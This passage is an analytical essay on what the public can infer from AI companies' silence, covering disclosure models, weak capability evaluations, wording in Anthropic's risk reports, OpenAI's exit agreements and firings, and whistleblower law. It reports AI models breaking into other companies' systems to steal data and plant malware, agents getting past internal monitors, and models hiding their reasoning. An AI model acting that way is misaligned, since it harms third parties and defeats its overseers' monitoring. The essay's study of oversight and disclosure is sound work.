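About as many companies hide evidence when 90% of them have it as when 50% do, but the evidence they hide is worse, and a silent company is more than twice as likely to be hiding something. The public can't tell whether a silent company has looked for evidence. This helps companies with bad news and hurts those that haven't looked, because the public would guess 0.5 for a company that could prove it hadn't looked.

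A company can leave out an incident because it does not know about it, as three break-ins by Anthropic's models show. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, as Freedman and Hadfield describe, and by then the break-ins had gone unnoticed for months. A contractor had made them possible by accidentally connecting a test environment to the internet. The models stole data from one company and planted malware at another. The incidents dated back to April, and Anthropic made them public on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency.

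Anthropic said nothing about the break-ins before that review, but its staff are not known to have noticed them. The evidence was in logs that nobody had checked for break-ins. OpenAI's announcement changed what outsiders could infer from further silence, because they could now expect any large developer to search its logs. In Dye's terms, it was as if *p* had risen from 50% to 90%. This gave Anthropic a reason to disclose the break-ins that it had not had in June, though it may well have disclosed them anyway.

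A second case came out two weeks later, when Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous uses of its models. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal cybersecurity blog rud.is. After finding the gap, Anthropic revised its view of the risk that its models would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons. Anyone who relied on its earlier assurances about those weapons was relying on safeguards that were partly missing.

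Outsiders are even worse off when they do not know a model exists, because they cannot notice that its test results are missing. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) points out that a model can already be helping to build its successor while the public record ends with the previous generation.

### True results from weak tests

The unravelling argument also assumes that published evidence cannot mislead. An AI company risks the penalties for lying if it invents a test score, but it can truthfully report a reassuring score from a weak test.

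Zach Stein-Perlman made this criticism in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (AI Lab Watch, 2025). He examined companies' reports on whether their models can do dangerous things, such as help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. He thought the companies put too little effort into elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example by giving it suitable tools.

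The number of attempts alone can change the result. A model that solves a task one time in ten has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then allowed several attempts and reported about 0.72. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

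In Anthropic's tests on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 and the model before it scored 0.21. METR had previously got 0.51 from that earlier model on the same tasks. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but according to Stein-Perlman it did not explain why.

He also complained that companies left out the reasoning that led from the scores to their conclusions. OpenAI gave its o3 model four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model matched or clearly beat human experts on three of them, and OpenAI itself noted that the fourth was close to its ceiling. OpenAI still concluded that o3 lacked dangerous biological capabilities, without explaining how it reached that view or what score would have changed it. DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice biology tests with no human scores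 for comparison.

Anthropic provided the clearest example of selective disclosure. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, it wrote that one biology test was no longer hard enough to rule out danger. For Claude 4, it reported that its models scored below the threshold on that test, but it did not mention its earlier conclusion.

Companies publish too little for a systematic study of elicitation, so Stein-Perlman deliberately chose bad examples, as he acknowledged. A poor argument that a model is safe also doesn't show that it is dangerous. He accepted that Meta's model had no dangerous cyber abilities, even though Meta's tests could not have shown this. DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough that he found its conclusion plausible.

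Developers have since begun to explain their reasoning at greater length. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its case on misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) in eight numbered claims. It also has a section on how the case could be wrong, for instance if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Stein-Perlman had asked for this kind of reasoning.

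Outsiders have also begun to review that reasoning. METR (2026) examined the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on models automating research. Anthropic had concluded, partly from a survey of its staff, that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR found the evidence inadequate because the survey's sample was small and the argument neglected the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating an important field in the months after its release. METR's updated review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

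Reviewers have also started to assess several companies together. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part.

Meanwhile the tests have become less useful. According to rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated by August 2026, meaning its models scored too near the top for the results to rule much out. In 2025 a company could have answered much of Stein-Perlman's criticism by explaining its scores better, but a company whose models pass every test also needs new evidence.

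### Whether readers are sceptical enough

Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the assumption about readers in a laboratory experiment, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In each round, one player learned a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. That player could report the true number to a second player or send nothing, but could not lie. The second player then guessed the number. The second player earned more for a closer guess, while the first earned more for a higher guess.

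Players with high numbers usually revealed them, players with low numbers often hid them, and guessers who received nothing guessed too high on average. The players who hid low numbers predicted these guesses accurately on average. If guessers had been fully sceptical, they would have guessed 1 whenever they received nothing, and the game would have unravelled as Grossman and Milgrom described.

Suppose players reveal every 3, 4 and 5, reveal half of the 2s and hide every 1. The hidden numbers then average 1⅓. If guessers guess 2 when a player hides a number, they overshoot by two-thirds of a point on average, and a player with a 1 gains a full point by hiding it.

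Guessers became more sceptical when the experimenters told them the true number after each round. Readers of AI companies' reports seldom find out what a company left out, so they have little chance to learn how suspicious they should have been. Experiments in university laboratories are also an imperfect guide to how journalists and regulators behave. They may have more experience of being misled, but they face reports of nearly 200 pages rather than a single missing number.

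Even specialists can make this mistake with their own data. METR found that Anthropic had counted one person's blank answer in the February staff survey as a negative response.

### The August 2026 risk report

METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which gave readers an unusual chance to see what the company had left out.

The report Anthropic published on 14 August covered models up to 15 July. In the public version, which Brinsa quotes, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) told investors the same day that Anthropic did not yet believe its work was moving twice as fast.

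The private version was less certain, as Brinsa describes. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

The number 2 matters because Anthropic had written it into its own safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version that took effect in July. Anthropic crosses a threshold called "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" when two conditions hold:

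1. It observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

A reader of the public version would have concluded that Anthropic was below the threshold of 2, but would not have known whether it was at 1.2 or 1.97. The threshold would have been a distant concern at 1.2, but such things are hard to measure, so nobody could be confident that a company at 1.97 was still below it.

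In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also suggested that the wording "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was true if Anthropic's central estimate was right, and Anthropic could defend it as its best guess. Anthropic was probably not determined to hide its doubts. It gave the private version to METR, a reviewer that was free to reach its own conclusions, and although Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, the private wording was public by 10 November.

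The sentence still resembles the child's remark about dessert, because Anthropic had considered whether it might be above 2, found this plausible, and told the public only that it was "not yet" there. The public had the more reassuring version for 83 days, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and its chief executive was calling on the industry to slow down. This doesn't prove that Anthropic intended to mislead anyone. Whoever edited the public version may have wanted a short sentence, and may have thought "not yet" was justified because, according to the private version, the estimate was probably too high.

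Anthropic's fullest public response came from Sam McCandlish on the day METR published. In the text published by ETV Bharat, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. He did not mention the difference between the two versions, though his summary is closer to the private one. He promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed and of where it stood against its safety policy.

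By then the company had changed its public position, telling investors in the first week of November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thought it had already met it. She works at METR but took no part in its investigation and saw only the public evidence, including METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October. Because that estimate is for October, it does not show that the sentence in the August risk report was false.

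### Reasons to withhold

Disclosure can cost a company money for reasons other than embarrassment, for example if competitors learn something from it. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) adds such a cost to the unravelling argument. Suppose quality again runs from 0 to 1, every company has evidence, and publishing it costs the company *c*. Companies below some boundary *t* stay silent, and the public guesses that their quality is *t*/2. A company on the boundary must be indifferent between publishing and silence, so *t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

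With a cost of 0.1, the bottom fifth of companies say nothing, and with a cost of 0.3, the bottom 60% do, including some that are better than average. A reader who assumed the worst about every silent company would then be unfair to most of them.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* lists several risks of disclosure. If a company reveals how it divides its computing power, competitors may learn of a new training run long before the resulting model appears. They may also speed up their own research if they learn that a rival has shifted computing power to internal use. Details of how a company monitors its models could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade the monitoring. Tests for biological weapons raise similar concerns. A developer that explained exactly which steps its model failed at would answer Stein-Perlman, but it would also publish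 a list of the steps on which a weapon maker needs help.

McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions to a separate study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), arguing that the details would help competitors.

His argument is reasonable for the methods behind the speed-up, but it does not justify the wording of the August report. A competitor could not have copied anything from the words "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The news might have encouraged competitors to hurry, but Anthropic had already told them that its research was significantly faster, and a month later it published the share of research that Claude led. The sentence was directly relevant to whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold, and publishing it would have done the company little harm.

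A company can also say whether it has withheld anything important, without saying what. For example, METR's review of another part of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing, so readers don't have to guess whether a gap in the argument is a deletion.

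### Proposals for disclosing internal use

The proposals in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* concern models that do important work inside a company, such as writing training code or evaluating other models. The paper sorts the information into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Its questions include:

- What share of the computing power spent on running models goes to these internal models?
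- Do they usually work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days?
- What share of the changes to the company's training systems does a human expert review?
- Has the company tried to get a model to fool its monitors consistently?

To limit the downsides of disclosure, the paper suggests that companies publish summaries and give the details to regulators or to outside assessors bound by confidentiality. They could delay publishing some facts, such as which family a model belongs to, until competitors can no longer make much use of them. They would report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. The paper concedes that, even with these precautions, companies would still be embarrassed to disclose practices that outsiders find alarming. But that is a poor reason to exempt them, since embarrassing facts are the ones they are most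 likely to omit when reporting is voluntary.

California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and to send the state quarterly summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a description of how a company has used its models. Neither specifies which facts about internal use a company must disclose.

A fixed list of questions would help with both problems in Dye's model. Readers would see a blank where a company declined to answer, and a company required to run a test could not plausibly claim to have no result. In the model, a company with a 50% chance of having evidence can hide quality in the bottom 41% of the range. When that chance rises to 99%, it can hide only the bottom 9%.

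The choice of questions matters as much as the duty to answer them. In September 2026 Anthropic published several figures about its internal use of AI and suggested that other developers do the same. Business Today reported that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitoring system checked their actions in advance, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions.

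That comes to at least 21,000 blocked decisions, but the figure has little meaning without the monitor's catch rate. If every block was justified and the monitor catches nine in ten dangerous actions, it missed about 2,400 in August. If it catches one in ten, it missed about 190,000. Anthropic would have reported the same rate of one in 47,000 in either case. An outsider can narrow the range by attacking the monitors and counting how often the attacks succeed. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, so the catch rate against a skilled human attacker is below 100%. A standard list of questions should also include how often the company's own agents get past the monitors, which is a separate number.

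## What silence among staff shows

When a company leaves bad news out of its reports, some of its staff may know what is missing. Outsiders therefore often reassure themselves that if something were seriously wrong at an AI company, someone there would have said so. The inference has four premises:

1. Enough people at the company would know about the problem.
2. They would realise that it was serious.
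3. At least one of them would be willing to report it.
4. The report would reach the public.

Staff may not notice a problem, and when they do, their warnings may not reach the public. Nobody at Anthropic is known to have noticed its models' three break-ins before the company searched its logs. At OpenAI, two employees warned executives months before the attack on Hugging Face that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by twenty House Democrats, who cited The New York Times. The public did not hear about the warnings until after the attack.

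### Fifty insiders

Suppose 50 people would know about any serious safety problem, and each would have a 2% chance of speaking out about it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 stay silent is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Insiders also raise false alarms, so suppose each has a 0.2% chance of speaking out when there is no serious problem. The chance that all 50 stay silent is then 0.998⁵⁰, or about 90%.

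The likelihood ratio for a serious problem is therefore 0.36/0.90, or about 0.4, so silence is some evidence against one. If one company in five has a serious problem, total silence lowers the probability from 20% to about 9%. A warning from even one of the 50 would raise it from 20% to about 63%.

Now suppose that legal protection makes insiders more willing to speak, so that each has a 10% chance of reporting a serious problem if there is one. All 50 would then stay silent about it only around 0.5% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to about 0.006, and silence from all 50 lowers the probability of a serious problem from 20% to less than 0.2%. Their collective silence is now very strong evidence against a serious problem, even though most individuals would still say nothing if there were one.

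Both results depend on how many people know. If the company limits the information to five people, each with a 2% chance of speaking, the ratio is 0.91 and their silence is almost no evidence.

The calculation also treats the insiders' decisions as independent, but they have the same employer, own shares in the same company and have seen what happened to the last colleague who spoke out. Suppose there is a 30% chance that shared fear keeps all 50 quiet whatever they know. The ratio of 0.4 then rises to about 0.6, and the ratio of 0.006 rises to about 0.33. The smaller ratio rises more because protected insiders who knew about a serious problem would almost never all stay silent by chance, so if they did all stay silent, fear would be nearly the only explanation.

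Silence from 500 protected insiders is less reassuring than silence from 50. With the same 30% chance of shared fear, the ratio is about 0.54. In a group that large, someone would probably have raised a false alarm even if nothing were wrong, so total silence is mainly a sign that something is keeping people quiet.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Before May 2024, the public did not know that hundreds of former OpenAI staff might be bound by contract not to criticise the company. When employees left, OpenAI asked many of them to sign a release that included a non-disparagement agreement. Those who signed promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to anyone in a way likely to harm OpenAI's reputation. The promise had no end date, and anyone who broke it was liable for all the resulting damages. A second clause required them to keep the agreement secret,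 so they could not explain why they weren't criticising OpenAI.

OpenAI backed this with a threat to employees' vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Its documents allowed it to cancel the equity of people who did not sign, or to stop them selling it. For many, this equity was most of what they had earned at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

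The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the agreements in Vox on 17 May 2024. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." On 22 May Piper published more documents, including the incorporation papers of the company that holds employees' equity. Altman had signed them on 10 April 2023, and they gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel the equity or block its sale.

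The signature proves that Altman had access to the terms, but not that he read them, since chief executives sign many long documents that their lawyers prepare. His denial is also weak evidence, because he would have had a strong reason to deny knowing even if he had known. Piper's other documents are more damaging to OpenAI as a company. They show that its staff told a departing employee that not signing could affect their equity, so the clause was not forgotten boilerplate.

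OpenAI then dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers. It also wrote to former employees to release them from theirs, except where OpenAI had promised not to criticise them either. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators.

Anthropic had used milder terms. In mid-2024 a commentator, citing private information, claimed that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign secret non-disparagement agreements. Co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the company had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said that Anthropic was removing the terms and would not enforce them against people with safety concerns, and that anyone who had signed was free to say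 so. Several current and former employees had already said publicly that they had signed no such agreement. Their statements were true, but were only weak evidence about colleagues with different contracts.

### Reading missing denials

Soon after OpenAI began releasing former employees from non-disparagement agreements, an online post listed more than 500 who might have signed one. Only five of them had publicly reported being released. Some of those listed were by then working on AI policy or safety evaluations, where the public might rely on them to criticise OpenAI if necessary.

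The post proposed "non-disparagement canaries", modelled on a notice that some internet companies put on their websites saying they have never received a secret government demand for customer data. A company that later receives one cannot say so, but it can take the notice down. The post likewise invited former OpenAI staff to say publicly if they were free to speak. As more of them did, the silence of the others would become more conspicuous.

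A missing denial is weak evidence that someone is bound unless people who are free would usually issue one. Suppose half of the people on the list are still bound and cannot say they are free. If 90% of the free people would post a denial, a silent person has a 91% chance of being bound. If only 10% would, the chance is 53%, barely above the initial 50%.

Most of the objections in the comments were that few people who were free to speak would bother to. One former employee said this was because the legal position was still unclear, some people were taking their time, and most did not want to join a public controversy or criticise OpenAI. Another kept quiet after being released from his agreement because he thought its secrecy clause still stopped him from mentioning that it had existed. He spoke only after asking OpenAI's human resources department for permission.

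Piper also doubted that many people were still bound. She had been in touch with about half a dozen former employees she had interviewed earlier, and all said OpenAI had released them. Nobody had told her they had been left out, and she thought some would have contacted her anonymously if they had been. She was also inferring from silence, but her inference was stronger than the post's because she had promised sources confidentiality and had already heard from people in the same position. The post's author remained worried about senior people in policy and evaluation, who had a professional reason to clear up any doubt.

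The list was wrong about several people. Three whom it had named as working in policy or evaluation replied that they had never signed, and their names were removed. The invitation therefore produced information, mostly from those who replied.

A signatory who later went to work at METR raised a more basic objection. She could not recall the financial penalties ever affecting her decisions, and had assumed that the agreement did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. In her experience, other pressures did more to keep researchers quiet. Confidentiality agreements already covered anything they had seen inside a company. Companies could also punish critics informally, for example by collaborating with them less or making life harder for their friends who still worked there. And many researchers wanted to be seen as neutral experts rather than campaigners. If she is right, OpenAI removed only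 one cause of its former staff's silence when it released them from the agreement, and other causes may have mattered more.

She also liked a 2018 proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A company would mark certain public statements, such as a promise to pause development at some level of capability, and employees could anonymously attach objections that everyone could read. If staff trusted the system, the absence of objections would be much better evidence than ordinary silence, because they could object with little risk.

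### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026 (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*). All three had publicly criticised the direction of AI development. In a post reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

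The dispute began with a leak. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI investigated. Its security officers asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the researchers had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times.

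OpenAI maintains that the three researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information and were not fired for raising concerns. It told the Journal that staff were not allowed to use the messaging app Signal as the three had, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the breach went "beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three had published. They did not describe the breach, because they generally keep employment matters private. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI also claimed that each of the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the problem was wider than their dealings with outside evaluators.

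The researchers deny leaking the story and say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post included in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning.

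Balesni had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He told the Journal that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets before sharing it. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

Wang's case is different. OpenAI told her that it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that she had been given the access for recruiting and had asked for it to be removed, but that the IT department failed to act. It says she then opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong.

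Outsiders cannot tell from this why OpenAI fired the researchers. OpenAI's denial is almost no evidence either way, because a company that had retaliated against critics would deny it just as firmly as one that had not. The researchers' denials are slightly stronger evidence, because OpenAI could use its records to contradict them. But OpenAI might well keep quiet for legal reasons even if its records showed the researchers' denials were false, and some of the relevant messages no longer exist.

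The disappearing messages are also weak evidence of a leak. Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. If 90% of leakers and 60% of innocent researchers in his position would use disappearing messages, using them multiplies the odds of a leak by only 1.5.

Both accounts could also be largely true. OpenAI may have found real breaches but treated them more severely because the people were critics. To test this, an outsider would need to know how the company treats similar breaches by staff who don't criticise it. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what the three had shared and with whom, and whether it had fired anyone else who raised safety concerns or spoke to safety groups.

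Earlier disputes were just as hard to judge. In April 2024 OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, but he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document. In January 2026 it fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that the remaining staff know this.

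An outsider can be more confident about the effect of the October dismissals than about the reason for them. OpenAI's remaining staff mostly don't know what the three did either, so they can't be sure what conduct is safe. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but fear would be a normal reaction even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. Wang, quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on." According to thezvi, OpenAI's staff made no comment on the dismissals. They may have been afraid, persuaded by evidence they couldn't discuss, or uninformed, so their silence doesn't support either side.

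The dismissals also removed people who were unusually likely to speak. Suppose that three of the 50 insiders in the earlier example each had a 40% chance of reporting a serious problem and a 2% chance of raising a false alarm, and that the other 47 are as before. Total silence then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.1. If the three are dismissed, they can still talk, but they no longer see what happens inside the company, and silence from the remaining 47 has a ratio of about 0.43. Losing 6% of the knowledgeable insiders would therefore remove most of the reassurance that outsiders could take from silence.

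In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) concludes that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The attack on Hugging Face was an exception, because it left traces on another company's systems. When an incident leaves traces only inside the company that built the model, the public depends on that company or its staff to report it.

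### Preference falsification

People under social pressure may also publicly express views they don't hold, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he distinguishes this from self-censorship, which is keeping one's views to oneself. An employee who keeps quiet about a risk is self-censoring, while one who signs a statement of confidence in the company's safety work without having any is falsifying.

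The number of employees who publicly support a position reflects pressure as well as belief. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Altman, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding his return and the board's resignation. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* notes that several employees who left the following spring, including Kokotajlo, appear not to have signed. Many signatories no doubt wanted Altman back, but they could also see that nearly all their colleagues were signing, and the crisis threatened a planned sale of employees' shares. The letter can't show how many would have signed in private.

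Pressure can also make a count of supporters too low. Wang estimated that the 1,386 people who signed the 2026 petition for slower AI development were about 8–10% of the staff at leading AI companies. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of them worked at OpenAI. Some of the staff who didn't sign may have agreed with the petition but feared the consequences, and others may never have seen it, so not signing doesn't show that someone was opposed.

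Kuran's *Now Out of Never* (1991), on the revolutions in Eastern Europe, uses a simple model to explain why such silence can end suddenly. In the model, each person joins the opposition once enough others have. Imagine ten employees who all privately think their company is reckless. One will speak out alone. Each of the others will speak only after a certain number of colleagues have: 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The first speaks, nobody follows, and outsiders assume the other nine are content. But if one of the two people waiting for two colleagues becomes slightly braver and needs only one, that person speaks too, then the next, until nine of the ten have spoken.

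Nobody in the example has changed their opinion of the company, so a sudden wave of warnings may reflect a small change in courage rather than a new discovery about the models. The earlier silence was likewise poor evidence that staff were satisfied.

### Surveys that protect the people who answer

What people will admit depends on how they are asked. A law firm investigated Sam Altman's conduct after the 2023 crisis at OpenAI, and in March 2024 the company announced that the firm had found nothing that required his removal. According to Transformer, the Washington Post reported that staff had no confidential way to give the investigators information. Survey researchers have developed methods for asking sensitive questions without learning any individual's answer.

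In a list experiment, the researcher randomly divides people into two groups and gives each a list of items. The lists are identical except that one includes an extra, sensitive item. Respondents report how many of the items apply to them, but not which ones. If the average is 1.2 with the short list and 2.0 with the long one, the sensitive item applies to about 80% of people.

Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach, Kyle Marquardt and Ora John Reuter used this method in *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017) to test whether Russians were lying to pollsters in early 2015, when polls showed very high approval of Vladimir Putin. They showed respondents short lists of political figures, with or without Putin, and asked how many they supported. The results implied that about 80% supported him, within ten percentage points of the figure from direct questions. Frye and his colleagues concluded that most of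 the approval was real, so fear accounted for at most a small part of Putin's ratings at the time.

When they repeated the exercise between late 2020 and mid-2022, the results at face value suggested that Putin was 10 to 20 points less popular than the polls showed. But the researchers also ran placebo experiments, with extra items that nobody had reason to lie about, and those estimates were too low as well. People seem to undercount when a list is longer, so the researchers could not tell whether the gap came from fear, undercounting, or both.

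Randomised response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, hides individual answers behind chance. In a common version, each person secretly rolls a die before answering a yes-or-no question. On a 1 they say yes, on a 6 they say no, and on any other number they tell the truth. If *p* is the share of people whose true answer is yes, then

share answering yes = 1/6 + (4/6) × *p*

If 30% answer yes, *p*, the estimated share of people whose true answer is yes, is 20%. Nobody can know whether a particular yes came from the die. This protects people only partly, because a yes still raises the probability that their true answer is yes, from 20% to 56% in this example. Some people may also distrust the procedure and say no whatever they roll, which makes the estimate too low.

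Researchers could in principle use either method with staff at AI companies. A list experiment might ask employees how many of these statements are true of them: they changed teams in the past year, they use the company's models every day, they have worked at another AI developer, and they think the company has publicly understated a serious risk. Only half of the employees would see the last statement.

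The main obstacle is the small number of staff. If individual counts have a standard deviation of 0.9, a list experiment on 400 employees has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. With 50 employees the margin is about 50 points, which makes the result useless. Randomised response is more precise, with margins of about 7 points for 400 employees and 19 for 50 when the true share is 20%. Both methods could therefore show whether a view is widespread in a large company, but they couldn't detect a secret that five people know, because five people in 400 is only about 1%, which is smaller than either method's margin of error.

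Employees whose company has examined colleagues' personal phones may also suspect that its survey software keeps a record, so a real die would be better. An outside evaluator would be a more credible organiser than management, but would need the company's permission to reach staff. The company could also withhold a result it disliked, unless it had agreed beforehand to let the evaluator publish.

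### Legal protection for people who speak

Whistleblower laws are meant to make insiders more likely to speak, but ordinary ones mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

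California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. Since January 2026 it has protected employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The law lets them report, without retaliation, that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously within the company and tell them each month what it is doing about their report.

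The law also makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A company that refuses to explain a dismissal can therefore lose the case.

But SB 53 protects reports only to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect reports to journalists or to groups such as METR and Redwood Research, so it would probably not have protected Balesni's or Korbak's messages to outside researchers, whatever those contained. It might cover the warnings they gave inside OpenAI, if a court agreed that the danger was specific enough. It does not cover contractors or most engineers who work on other things.

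The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more people, protecting contractors and former staff as well as employees. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Those it protects can report to the authorities and, in some cases, go public, such as when the authorities fail to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. Its main limits are that the report must concern a breach of the law, and that an American company's staff in San Francisco would normally have to rely on American employment law.

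The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend protection across the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. The last category would cover some of the legal but dangerous conduct that the 2024 signatories had in mind.

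Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken the existing protection. For the most powerful models, it would replace state safety laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, with federal rules, according to the office of one of its sponsors, cited in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If it displaced SB 53's employee protections without an equivalent, staff would have less reason to speak, and their silence would be less informative.

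Even a good law might not make public silence more informative, because outsiders won't hear about an insider's report to the Attorney General unless the Attorney General tells them. From 2027, SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish an anonymized annual summary of such reports. If staff know about the channel and trust it, a year with no reports would be better evidence than a year with no leaks.

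## When staff speak at their own expense

Whistleblower laws encourage staff to speak by reducing what they stand to lose. But a loss can also help the audience, because someone who gives up a great deal to say something probably believes it.

### A price that only a believer would pay

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when this kind of inference is sound. In his model, employers cannot see which applicants are able, but able people find education easier. Suppose able workers produce goods worth 2 and others produce goods worth 1. A year of education costs an able worker 0.5 and anyone else 1. Employers pay 2 to people with enough education and 1 to everyone else.

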